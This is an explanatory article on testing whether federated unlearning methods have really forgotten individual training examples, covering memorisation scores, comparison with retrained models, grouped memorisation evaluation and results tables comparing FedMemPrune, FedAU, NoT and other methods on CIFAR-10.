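# Testing whether individual training examples have been forgotten after federated unlearning

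## What does it mean for a federated model to forget one example?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on records that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. Each holder, called a client, trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the clients' results into one global model. Google has used it to improve next-word prediction on its phone keyboard, and medical researchers have used it to predict the oxygen needs of COVID-19 patients from X-rays, laboratory results and vital signs.

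Federated unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of certain records from a trained federated model without training it again from the start. Deleting the records from a client's disk is easy, but removing their effect on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is harder because no parameter belongs to any one record. Testing whether a model has forgotten a record therefore requires a definition of forgetting that does not depend on finding the record inside the model.

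### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated averaging, which is still the baseline algorithm of the field. Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current global model, $w_t$.
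2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the error on the batch, makes the change and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all its records several times.
3. The client uploads its altered model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The records themselves never leave.
4. The server averages the uploads, giving more weight to clients with more records: $w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} w_{t+1}^k$, where $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$ and $n$ is the total.

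Suppose one client has 600 records and another has 200. After local training, one parameter is 1.0 in the first client's model and 2.0 in the second's. The new global value, weighted by record count, is 0.75 × 1.0 + 0.25 × 2.0 = 1.25. Both clients start the next round from 1.25.

That last step makes unlearning difficult. A single photo slightly changes the parameters during one batch on one client. Averaging shrinks the change, but what remains becomes part of the starting point for every other client, whose own updates would have been slightly different without it. In their survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks*, Ng, Daluwatta and colleagues (2026) point out that subtracting a client's past updates is therefore not enough, since later states of the model depend on them. Waiting does not help much either. In experiments for another survey, *Federated Unlearning*, Romandini, Mora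 and colleagues (2024) found that global models did markedly better on the data of clients that had taken part in training, and that this advantage faded very slowly after a client left.

### IID data, non-IID data and the Dirichlet split

How much a record matters to the global model depends partly on what data the other clients hold. Assigning records to clients at random would give each client a small, representative sample of the whole dataset. Such data are IID, short for independent and identically distributed. Real clients' data are rarely IID, since one phone may hold mostly photos of dogs and another mostly photos of receipts. McMahan and colleagues treated such non-IID data as a defining feature of the federated setting.

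Researchers mostly work with public image collections, so they create the unevenness themselves. The usual method comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, which extended an earlier use of the same idea. For each simulated client, they draw a list of class proportions $q$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of proportions, written $q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$. Here $p$ is the overall mix of classes and $\alpha$ controls how much each client's mix can differ from it. Every client has the same mix when $\alpha$ is very large, and each holds a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Hsu and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, among 100 clients with 500 images each. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy,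 and this rose to 76.9% when the server carried part of each round's change over into the next.

*Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls this recipe common practice and uses an alpha of 0.5 to represent severe unevenness. The recipe is a limited imitation of real life because it varies how many cat photos each client has but draws them all from one pool. Real clients also differ in their cameras, their handwriting or their patients.

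### Deleting a client, a class or a single example

Ng and colleagues distinguish client unlearning, which removes everything one client contributed, from class unlearning, after which the model should no longer recognise a whole category, and sample unlearning, which removes some of a client's records and keeps the rest. When the client is a phone, client and sample unlearning may be nearly the same, because the phone holds one person's data. A hospital holds many patients' scans, so when one patient withdraws consent, only that patient's scans should be removed, and the hospital stays in the federation with the rest.

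Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives the patient, like any individual, a right to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her", for instance after withdrawing consent. The right has exceptions, including for legal duties to keep data and for some kinds of research. The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), a review that drew answers from 764 organisations, describes erasure as one of the most frequently exercised data rights.

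Whether the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on what the model still contains. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB took the view that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It would treat a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant "for any data subject". The opinion concerns anonymity and sets no test for unlearning. But a finding that a model has forgotten its deleted records on average would not satisfy a standard worded like that, because the model could still contain one patient's scan.

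### The retrained model as the standard

The forget set contains the training examples whose influence should be removed, which may be one photo or a client's entire collection. The retain set contains all the other training examples. The original model is trained on both sets together. An unlearning method alters the original model to produce the unlearned model. The retrained model is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

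Ng and colleagues call retraining the gold standard because the retrained model is free of the forget set's influence. In a federation, retraining is often impractical. It takes as many resources as the original training, and some of the clients that took part may have left, along with their records. Practical methods try to use fewer resources. In FedEraser, for example, the server stores clients' past updates and later recalibrates them to rebuild a model without the departing client, at up to four times the speed of retraining. Models produced by such methods need to be checked against a retrained model.

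The check takes more than comparing two models, because retraining has no unique result. Training starts from random parameter values and processes the records in random order. Federated training adds randomness in which clients the server picks each round and which uploads arrive late. Running the same procedure twice on the same retain set therefore produces two different models. Retraining defines a probability distribution over the models the procedure could produce.

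Romandini and colleagues write the requirement in these terms. Let $w^u$ be the unlearned weights, $w^r$ the retrained weights and $g$ some function that reads information off a set of weights. Unlearning is perfect if

$$KL(g(w^u), g(w^r)) = 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they are identical. Approximate unlearning asks only that the divergence stay below a small threshold. No one can estimate a distribution over millions of weights from a handful of training runs, so in practice $g$ is something modest, such as the answers the model gives to chosen inputs.

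Randomness in retraining hardly affects overall accuracy, but it matters a lot for individual records. In *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained a CIFAR-10 model several times without one of its ten clients, with data split at an alpha of 0.5. Accuracy on the missing client's images was 80.41%, give or take 0.09 points. On the 5% of those images that depended most on having been in training, it was 12.15%, give or take 8.80 points.

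The problem is worse for a single photo, because one model classifies it either correctly or incorrectly. If 40% of retrained models classify a photo correctly, someone who trains only one for comparison will probably see it get the photo wrong, and may conclude without good evidence that an unlearned model that gets it right has failed to forget it. The standard error in estimating that 40% would be about 15 percentage points with ten retrained models and about 5 with a hundred.

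### The memorisation score

The same comparison, between training with a record and training without it, gives a measure of how much a model depends on that record. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proposed it. Let $S$ be the training set, $A$ the training procedure and $h$ a model that the procedure produces. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

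$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i].$$

The first term is the probability that a model trained on all of $S$ gives the example its recorded label. The second is the same probability for a model trained on $S$ without that example. Both probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, so the score describes the training procedure and the data rather than any single model.

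A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the recorded label, even when that label is wrong. Models trained with an ordinary photo of a cat on a sofa label it correctly 98% of the time. Models trained without it do so 97% of the time, because they have learned from thousands of similar cats, so the score is 0.01. The score is much higher for a photo of a hairless cat in a knitted jumper, the only one of its kind in the collection, or a photo of a dog mislabelled "cat". Models trained with such a photo predict its recorded label 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so only 10% of the time, so the score is 0.85.

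Feldman counts a label as memorised if its memorisation score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. The average score over a dataset equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy on new data. For example, a model with 99% accuracy on its training images and 76% on new ones has an average memorisation score of around 0.23.

This is a narrow sense of the word. A high score means that training on the example caused the model's answer to it, which *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, calls self-influence. It does not mean that anyone could reconstruct the photo from the model. An example with a low score may still have left other traces, such as slightly higher confidence.

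A record's score also depends on the other records in the training data. If a client holds two nearly identical photos of the jumpered cat, the model can still learn the label from one when the other is removed, so both score low. If both are removed, the model may no longer learn the label. Wei and colleagues therefore use a version of the score that removes a whole forget set at once. A record's score can also rise when other people's records are removed. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) removed the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images whose presence in training was easiest to detect and trained new models on the remaining 45,000. Based on the earlier measurements, they expected detection to succeed about 15 times less often, but it still succeeded about half as often as before, because images that had been hard to detect became the new outliers. A score measured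 before a round of deletions may therefore be out of date afterwards.

### Estimating the score

Computing the score as defined means training many models without example 1, many more without example 2, and so on. Estimating it with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each of $n$ examples takes on the order of $n/\sigma^2$ training runs, or about five million for 50,000 examples and a $\sigma$ of 0.1.

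Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated every example's score from the same set of models. They trained thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the training data. An example's estimated score is the share of models trained with it that got it right, minus the share of models trained without it that did. They used 4,000 models for CIFAR-100 (small photos in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits), so about 2,800 were trained with any given example and 1,200 without it. Their error bound then gives a standard error of at most about 0.035.

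Feldman and Zhang's estimate differs slightly from the original definition because it describes the example's effect in a training set 30% smaller than the real one, where rare kinds of example are even rarer. Larger subsets would come closer to the definition but leave too few models trained without each example. Feldman and Zhang regard 70% as a rough balance, and their scores agreed well between repeated runs and between different network designs of similar accuracy.

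Memorisation was common in CIFAR-100, where 18,099 of the 50,000 training images scored above 0.25, and in ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, where about 32% of images scored at least 0.3. There was little in MNIST, where the examples are plentiful and very similar. The images with scores near 1 were atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled.

Feldman and Zhang tried to save computing time by training a network once on all of CIFAR-100, freezing everything except its last layer, and retraining only that layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster, but only 38 images now scored above 0.25. The new last layers still correctly labelled images left out of their own training, because the frozen layers beneath had been trained on those images. An operator who tried to make a model forget by retraining only its last layer would have the same problem.

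### Why rare examples get memorised

Feldman's explanation of why good training procedures memorise examples, even mislabelled ones, starts from how real data is distributed. A class like "bird" is a mixture of many subpopulations, such as sparrows on a feeder, owls in flight and kingfishers half hidden by leaves. A few subpopulations are common, but a great many are rare, and the rare ones together make up the long tail of the distribution. In a dataset of $n$ examples, some subpopulations will have exactly one representative.

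Suppose the training data contain a single odd picture labelled "bird", and nothing else in the data predicts that label. Memorising it will help with new pictures if it represents a subpopulation that makes up about one in $n$ of all pictures, but not if it is a freak that will never recur. One example is not enough to distinguish these cases. Since the useful cases carry a lot of weight in a long-tailed distribution, the best policy is to memorise both, which means memorising mislabelled oddities too. Feldman worked through a case with 50,000 subpopulations, 50,000 examples and frequencies inversely proportional to rank. About 17% of the examples were the only ones from their subpopulation, and a procedure that did not fit them would have an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

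That result concerns an abstract model, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's experiments provide some evidence from real datasets. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image noticeably raised accuracy on one test image, and the two images usually looked alike. Removing the training images in those pairs cut accuracy on their test partners from 72% to 45%, and total test accuracy by 2.5 points. Some of the strongest pairs were near-duplicates left by the way the dataset was collected. The overall benefit on ImageNet was also modest, since leaving out the most memorised 32% of images lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, against 2.6 for a random 32%. Memorisation does seem to improve accuracy, as the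 theory predicts, though much of what models memorise may help them little.

Unlearning therefore tends to have the most to remove when a record is unusual. If an unlearned model still gives the jumpered cat its label, that suggests it has not forgotten the photo, because 95% of models trained with the photo would give that label and only 10% of models trained without it would. The same answer for the cat on the sofa carries almost no information, because the two figures are 98% and 97%. In both cases, a check has to test whether the unlearned model treats the example as models that never saw it would.

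## Should a forgotten example still be classified correctly?

A forgotten example should usually still be classified correctly. Models retrained without the cat on the sofa would still label it correctly almost every time, so an unlearned model that always gets it wrong has lost more than retraining would have removed.

### How retrained models treat deleted data

Wei and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10. They trained a global model with ten clients, then left one client out and trained three new models from scratch with the other nine. The table gives the share of images each model labelled correctly.

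| Model | Departing client's images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.37% | 76.08% |
| Retrained, first run | 79.06% | 73.96% |
| Retrained, second run | 80.28% | 74.52% |
| Retrained, third run | 80.49% | 75.31% |

Retraining without the client's data lowered accuracy on that data by about 19 points. The retrained models still classified roughly four in five of those images correctly, so an unlearning method that reduced accuracy on them to zero would fall about 80 points short of its target, the retrained models' accuracy.

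The retrained models trained on neither the departing client's images nor the test images, so their accuracy on the two sets should be about equal if clients receive their images at random. A client with an unusual mix of classes can come out higher or lower, depending on how hard those classes are, which could account for a gap of five points. But in the same paper, when images were distributed evenly at random, the retrained models averaged 90.31% on the departing client's images and only 74.79% on test images. Neither class mix nor chance explains a gap that size between two random samples of thousands of images, and Wei and colleagues do not discuss it. One possible cause is some exposure to the departing client's images during retraining, which would make the benchmark too lenient. With a nearly even split (an alpha of 10), the figures were 77.76% and 78.59%, about equal as expected.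 It seems safe to conclude that retrained models classify most deleted images correctly, but the 90% figure needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

Wei and colleagues also recorded the probability that each retrained model gave to the correct label for each image. Most images were classified correctly by every model. Results for the others varied from run to run, which Wei and colleagues attributed to rare features that the remaining data barely cover.

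### The argument for leaving shared information in place

Wei and colleagues use these observations to argue what unlearning should remove. They take the retrained model as the target. The original model differs from it by whatever the forget set adds beyond the retain set. They express this difference as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

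To divide that amount into parts they use partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced for cases where several sources carry information about one target. Here the sources are the retain set $D_r$ and the forget set $D_u$, and the target is the model's parameters $\Phi$:

$$I(\Phi; D_r, D_u) = \mathrm{Unq}(D_r) + \mathrm{Unq}(D_u) + \mathrm{Rdn} + \mathrm{Syn}.$$

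Unique information (Unq) comes from one source and not the other. Redundant information (Rdn) is available from either. Synergistic information (Syn) is available only from the two together. Williams and Beer illustrate synergy with a target bit that is 1 when two source bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither source bit alone gives any information about the target, but together they determine it.

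Loosely speaking, the appearance of an ordinary cat is redundant information, because many clients' photos show it. The label of the hairless cat in the jumper is unique to one client. If one client has only cats and another has only dogs, the difference between cats and dogs is synergistic, because neither collection contains it on its own.

The retain set alone provides its unique information and the redundant information it shares with the forget set. Subtracting both from the total leaves the forget set's unique information plus the synergy, which Wei and colleagues argue is small enough to neglect. They identify the forget set's unique information with memorisation in Feldman's sense. Unlearning should therefore remove what the model memorised from the forget set and keep what the remaining clients' data also support.

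They give three supporting reasons:

- **Generalisation.** Shared information often consists of broad patterns that help with new data, so removing it may lower the model's accuracy in general.
- **Fairness between clients.** A remaining client whose records resemble the deleted ones stands to lose more accuracy than a client whose records do not.
- **Relearning.** Further training on the retain set can bring the shared patterns back, so removing them may achieve nothing lasting.

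The first two reasons concern harm to other people, and someone who thinks the right to erasure outweighs that harm need not accept them. Fairness is also a matter of degree. Wei and colleagues measured how far each remaining client's change in loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) departed from the average change, so a score of zero would mean that every client was affected equally. At an alpha of 0.5, retraining scored 0.031, their own unlearning method scored 0.044, and six others scored between 0.076 and 0.220. Some unevenness is a normal result of losing a client's data, and only unevenness beyond that of retraining counts against a method. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) make a different complaint about fairness, that exact methods typically make every client take part in retraining, including those with no connection to the deletion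 request.

The relearning argument holds only where training continues. If the operator freezes the model after the deletion, nothing will bring the shared patterns back.

### Can synergy be neglected?

This is the weakest step in the argument. Wei and colleagues support it by approximating the retrained parameters without retraining. They start from the original model and add up the gradients of the deleted examples, which describe how each example would change the parameters. They then scale the total by the curvature of the loss on the retain set to estimate the change in the parameters. A remainder term covers everything the estimate misses. They place the synergy mainly in this remainder, which they treat as negligible under a standard smoothness assumption.

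But the estimate itself mixes the two datasets. Its gradients come from the forget set and its curvature from the retain set, and both are computed at a model trained on both sets. The derivation does not confine the joint contribution to the remainder.

In a toy version of federated averaging, two clients each toss a fair coin and record 0 or 1, and the server publishes only the average, which can be 0, ½ or 1. The two tosses together provide 1.5 bits of information about the average, and either toss alone provides 0.5 bits, so the second client adds 1 bit to what the first provides. Under Williams and Beer's definition, the 0.5 bits are redundant and the added bit is synergy. Neither client has any unique information, so an operator who removed only the second client's unique information would remove nothing.

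The problem extends beyond this extreme toy case. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain and information loss* (2016) recounts Williams and Beer's result that an older measure, co-information, equals redundancy (shared information) minus synergy. If the forget set and the retain set are independent draws from a fixed distribution, co-information cannot be positive, so synergy must be at least as large as redundancy. Wei and colleagues describe the clients' data as samples from one underlying distribution. If those samples are independent, redundancy cannot be large while synergy is negligible. The inequality can fail when the datasets depend on each other, for instance because both contain the same photo.

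Measuring the parts directly would answer the question, but researchers disagree about how to define them. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the decomposition to language models and describes its terms, especially the redundant part, as challenging to define and compute.

One of Wei and colleagues' own experiments also undermines the approximation. They moved the original model's parameters in a straight line towards those of a retrained model and recorded the loss along the line. The loss rose sharply as soon as they left the original model and fell gradually as they approached the retrained one. The two models therefore lie in different basins, regions of low loss separated by higher loss. The slope and curvature at the bottom of one basin poorly predict where another lies, so there is little reason to expect the approximation's remainder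 to be small.

This does not prove that the synergy is large. Training runs end far apart even when the data are the same. The distance between the original model and one retrained model was 141.757, and between two retrained models it was 141.913. Most of the separation seems to come from the randomness of training, and very little from the deleted records.

Matching the retrained model remains a sound criterion however large the synergy is. A retrained model lacks all information that depended on the forget set, whether unique or synergistic, and has whatever the retain set can supply alone. A tester can therefore compare the unlearned and retrained models without measuring the unique and synergistic information separately. However, the tester can no longer assume that an unlearning method need only remove memorised information.

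Distance between parameters is not a useful measure, because two equally valid retrained models are as far from each other as from the original. Accuracy can also mislead, because models with similar accuracy can differ internally. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, applied several unlearning methods to a network trained on ImageNet, with 100 random classes to forget. The unlearned models came close to the retrained model's accuracy, but their internal features, the intermediate values from which the last layer computes its answer, stayed closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. Removing whole classes is a much larger change than removing one photo, but an unlearned model could likewise give a photo the same label as a retrained model while keeping a trace of it internally.

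### When another client holds a near-duplicate

If two friends have almost the same group photo on their phones and one asks to have hers removed, a model retrained without it may still label it as confidently as before, because the other friend's copy remains in the training data. The same can happen when one client holds two near-identical photos.

In *Data Duplication*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed how strong this effect can be in non-federated training. They put the same trigger, a pattern that makes a model assign an image to a chosen class, into two matching sets of CIFAR-10 images. After they removed one set and retrained from scratch, the model still put the removed images in the chosen class 99.6% of the time.

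Ye and colleagues call this a failure of the gold standard. That is right if the aim was to stop the model responding to the content of those images. If the aim was to remove one set's contribution, retraining did so completely, and the response comes from the other set. The difference matters in a dispute because, as they point out, an adversary could plant copies of someone else's data, request deletion of the copies and then cite the model's response as proof that the operator cheated. A comparison with retrained models would clear the operator, because the retrained models respond in the same way.

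Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one cannot settle whether a second copy of a forgotten example should stay in the training data. If a patient has the same scan on file at two hospitals and withdraws consent at both, the forget set has to include both copies, and the retrained model used for comparison has to be trained without either. If two friends disagree about removing a group photo, someone has to decide how far one person's request reaches, because no measurement on the model can determine that.

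Federated learning makes such cases harder to spot because the server cannot search the clients' records for copies, and the client asking for a deletion may not know that a copy exists. Searching only for exact copies would also miss altered ones. Ye and colleagues trained a network to alter images so that they looked different but produced nearly the same features in an image classifier, in order to evade deduplication software.

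They also describe an attack on federated unlearning that exploits shared information. In every round, a malicious client uploads the global model it just received, or a disguised version, as if it were the result of local training. At the end, it asks the server to unlearn all its uploads. Those uploads contain what the model learned from everyone else, so a method that erased their whole content could ruin the model for all the clients. Retraining without the malicious client would keep what the others contributed.

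### When someone wants the model to stop recognising them

A person may not want a face-recognition model to identify them at all, regardless of which photos it trained on. Deleting one client's photos of them will not prevent the model from identifying them if other clients have more.

The outcome of a wider deletion depends on how the model works. Some models choose from a fixed list of names, and if every client deletes every photo labelled with the person's name, such a model retrained on the rest has no examples from which to learn that name. In an equivalent experiment on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues removed all the images of one class from all ten clients, and the retrained model's accuracy on those images was 0%. In this case, forgetting an example means misclassifying it, and the usual comparison with a retrained model works without adjustment.

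Other face-recognition models turn each face into a list of numbers and compare the lists. They can match two photos of a person who never appeared in the training data, so retraining without that person's photos may change very little. An unlearned model could match the retrained one perfectly and still identify the person. A request to prevent that identification is about what the model can do, so it needs a standard other than matching a retrained model. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) defines the unlearning of a feature separately from the unlearning of data points. It limits how much information an audited output carries about the thing to be forgotten. For the person in the photos, a similar test would measure how well anyone could still identify them from the model's output.

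### Forgetting too much

An unlearning method can also push accuracy on the deleted data below the retrained level. Wei and colleagues' method, FedMemPrune, resets a chosen share of the parameters to random values, starting with those that matter least to the remaining clients' data, and then trains the model further on the retain set. At an alpha of 0.5, retraining gives 80.41% accuracy on the departing client's images. Further training with no reset left accuracy at 96.30%, so the model had forgotten very little. Resetting 40% of the parameters brought it to 80.72%, almost the same as retraining. Resetting 60% lowered it to 78.72%, and accuracy on test images fell from 75.36% to 73.47%, below retraining's 74.93%.

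Resetting the parameters that mattered most to the deleted data produced a larger overshoot. In a separate test with evenly split data, this rule left test accuracy at 70.29%, 4.5 points below retraining. Parameters that matter to one client's photos evidently also matter to other people's photos.

Excessive forgetting can also expose the deletion. Suppose an outsider has 10,000 ordinary photos, 100 of which the operator has unlearned on request, and the model normally misclassifies 3% of such photos, whether or not it trained on them. If unlearning matches retraining, the model misclassifies about 3 of the 100 unlearned photos, the same rate as for the rest, so an error doesn't help the outsider tell which photos were unlearned. If the method instead forces an error on every photo it unlearns, the outsider finds about 397 errors, 100 of them on unlearned photos. A misclassified photo then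 has about a 25% chance of having been unlearned, compared with 1% for a photo picked at random, so the error reveals information about a person who asked for privacy.

Clients can detect deletions more easily than outsiders because the server sends them the global model during training. A client that keeps a copy from before the deletion can look for photos that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Even perfect unlearning leaves some of this evidence, since a retrained model would often misclassify the photo of the cat in the jumper. But it would rarely misclassify the cat on the sofa, so forcing an error on that photo reveals a deletion that retraining would have hidden.

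Wei and colleagues measured the accuracy lost to excessive forgetting but did not test whether anyone could detect deletions from the resulting errors. The difficulty of detection probably depends on how extreme the errors are and how many photos an attacker can try. In any case, a test has to check for both too much and too little forgetting. It should do this on individual images or subsets of the forget set, because a method that forgets ordinary images too thoroughly and unusual ones hardly at all can still produce the right average.

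## What does average accuracy hide, and how does grouping by memorisation reveal it?

An unlearned model can nearly match a retrained model's average accuracy on the forget set and still not have forgotten the images it had memorised most strongly. Wei and colleagues found this in a test of FedAU, a method that uses random labels to disturb what a model has learned from the deleted data and then retrains only its last layer. They trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten clients, each holding a random tenth of the images, and used FedAU to remove one client. The resulting model classified 89.09% of that client's images correctly, close to the retrained models' 90.31%. But on the 5% of those images whose correct classification depended most on their being in the training set, its accuracy was 77.87%, compared with 12.80% for the retrained models.

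### Grouped memorisation evaluation

Wei and colleagues found this gap with a method they call grouped memorisation evaluation. They group the examples in the forget set by how much the model's prediction on each one depended on having it in the training data, then compare the unlearned and retrained models within each group.

The sorting uses a version of Feldman's memorisation score:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i,y_i) = \Pr_{\Phi \leftarrow f(D_r \cup D_u)}[\Phi(x_i)=y_i] - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Pr[\Phi_r^{j}(x_i)=y_i].$$

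Here $f$ is the federated training procedure, and $\Phi_r^1$ to $\Phi_r^J$ are $J$ models retrained on the retain set, $D_r$, without any of the forget set, $D_u$. Wei and colleagues set $J$ to 3.

If the original model and all three retrained models label the cat on the sofa correctly, its score is 0. If the original model labels the cat in the jumper correctly and all three retrained models get it wrong, its score is 1. If one of the three gets it right instead, the score is 2/3.

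Wei and colleagues then rank the examples from highest score to lowest and divide them into four bands of 5% each and one group with the remaining 80%. With 5,000 images in the forget set, each band has 250 and the last group has 4,000. Following Feldman's long-tail theory, they treat the top 20% as memorised and assume that the other 80% contain mainly information that is also in the remaining clients' data.

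For each group $T_p$, they calculate the gap

$$\Delta M_{T_p} = \left| M(\Phi_u, T_p) - M(\Phi_r, T_p) \right|,$$

where $\Phi_u$ is the unlearned model, $\Phi_r$ stands for the retrained models and $M$ is a measure of performance. They use accuracy, though the formula would also work with loss, which could reveal a model that gets a photo wrong but remains unusually close to getting it right. If unlearning has matched retraining, the gap should be near zero in every group.

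Measuring accuracy in each of the five groups is a more demanding test than measuring overall accuracy, but an unlearned model could pass both and still reveal information specific to the forget set. Romandini and colleagues use the standard that no function an attacker could design should extract such information, and these tests cover only two of the possible functions.

### The results on CIFAR-10

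Wei and colleagues compared their method, FedMemPrune, with FedAU and five other existing methods. NoT flips the sign of some of the model's weights and then trains the model further. FedRecovery uses a stored history of updates to reduce the departing client's influence, and adds noise. FedOSD and an earlier method use gradient ascent, which changes the parameters to increase the error on the deleted data. The remaining method uses estimates of the loss's curvature to guide how it changes the parameters. The table shows percentage accuracy when clients received their images at random.

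| Method | Top 5% | 5–10% | 10–15% | 15–20% | Other 80% | Whole forget set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier gradient ascent | 58.27 | 82.27 | 92.13 | 94.00 | 97.84 | 94.89 | 74.72 |
| Curvature-guided | 53.33 | 70.00 | 76.53 | 87.07 | 98.33 | 93.16 | 68.13 |
| FedRecovery | 73.87 | 85.47 | 91.87 | 94.27 | 97.51 | 95.55 | 70.81 |
| FedAU | 77.87 | 78.67 | 82.93 | 83.60 | 91.67 | 89.09 | 62.48 |
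| FedOSD | 66.80 | 83.47 | 91.87 | 91.07 | 97.05 | 94.51 | 70.39 |
| NoT | 36.40 | 66.27 | 82.00 | 85.20 | 96.22 | 91.06 | 74.56 |
| FedMemPrune | 20.27 | 50.40 | 70.93 | 85.60 | 98.66 | 90.56 | 74.97 |
| Retrained | 12.80 | 34.40 | 77.60 | 92.13 | 99.12 | 90.31 | 74.79 |

FedAU's total accuracy on the forget set looked plausible because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out. Compared with the retrained models, it got about 163 more images right in the top band, 111 more in the second and 13 more in the third, but 21 fewer in the fourth and 298 fewer among the other 4,000. The top four bands together raised its accuracy on the whole forget set by about 5.3 points, mostly through surviving memorisation, and damage to ordinary images lowered it by about 6.0 points.

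FedAU is 0.7 points below retraining when calculated from those two figures, but 1.22 points below in the published totals. The group accuracies do not add up exactly to the published totals for any method, and for NoT the difference is 0.6 points. Wei and colleagues do not explain why, but the mismatch is far too small to account for the cancellation.

FedAU's failure in the top band would be expected from Feldman and Zhang's experiment with frozen layers, since the layers below the last one had trained on the deleted images. FedAU's test accuracy was 12 points below that of retraining, so a tester could have noticed that the model was damaged, but not that it still memorised deleted images.

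NoT would have passed both checks. Its accuracy was within 0.75 points of retraining on the forget set and within 0.23 points on test images. But it correctly classified 36.40% of the top band, nearly three times the retrained models' figure, and 66.27% of the second band, compared with 34.40% for the retrained models.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-100. The method whose total was closest to retraining's, differing by 0.16 points, was 30.80 points too high in the top band. FedMemPrune's total differed by 0.57 points, but it was only 7.60 points too high in the top band. Choosing between them by their totals would have meant choosing the one that had forgotten much less.

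The direction of each gap also matters, but the formula removes it by taking the absolute value. In the second band of CIFAR-10, NoT's gap was 31.87 points because the model retained too much, which is a privacy problem. In the second band of EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, its gap was 22.89 points because the model was damaged and got only 75.33% right, compared with 98.22% for the retrained models. A tester should therefore report the gaps with their signs.

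### How FedMemPrune removes memorised examples

FedMemPrune has three steps:

1. Each remaining client calculates how its own data would change each parameter, and the server averages the results.
2. The server takes the parameters with the smallest average changes and gives them new random values, drawn in the same way as at the start of training.
3. The remaining clients train the model further, for 30 rounds in the case of CIFAR-10.

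FedMemPrune does not need the departing client to take part, and it takes about half as long as retraining. On evenly split CIFAR-10, its gap from retraining in the top band was 7.47 points, compared with 23.60 for NoT, the next best method. On evenly split EMNIST, NoT was closer to retraining in the top band, with a gap of 1.11 points compared with 5.67 for FedMemPrune, but FedMemPrune did much better in the second band.

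Wei and colleagues also tried deleting 5,000 individual images scattered across all ten clients, as if an operator had saved up many small requests and handled them together. This is closer to the case of one patient leaving a hospital's dataset, although the test still measures the requests as a batch. With evenly split data, FedMemPrune classified 24.00% of the top band correctly, compared with 18.67% for the retrained models.

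The result depends heavily on how many parameters the server resets. With data split at an alpha of 0.5, resetting 20% of the parameters left accuracy in the top band at 43.30%, while resetting 40% lowered it to 25.55%. Wei and colleagues suggest choosing the share to reset based on how strongly the parameters respond to the retain set, which avoids retraining a model first. For CIFAR-100, their rule gives about 70%, less than the 80% and 85% they used in the main experiments.

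Wei and colleagues' explanation of why FedMemPrune works is less convincing than its results. They argue that memorised information sits mainly in parameters the other clients barely use. Balordi, Manini and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025), resetting the parameters most sensitive to the deleted data. Wei and colleagues compared two such rules by resetting about 5% of the parameters under each and measuring accuracy before any further training. Resetting the parameters that mattered least to the retain set left accuracy at 29.60% on the most memorised tenth of the images and 52.37% on the least memorised 60%. Resetting those that mattered most to the forget set left it at 19.00% and 28.52% respectively.

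The first rule did spare ordinary images more, but resetting one in twenty parameters still left the model wrong on almost half of them, so those parameters can hardly be redundant. Memorised images may also be more fragile, so that almost any damage would affect them first, wherever the model stores what it has learned about them. Once further training followed the reset, the choice of parameters made only a moderate difference. Five rules, including FedMemPrune's, left accuracy in the top band between 15.20% and 26.80%.

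### Why comparing parameters does not work

Comparing the parameters of the unlearned and retrained models doesn't necessarily avoid the problem of averages, even though it takes every parameter into account. The usual measure is L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding parameters.

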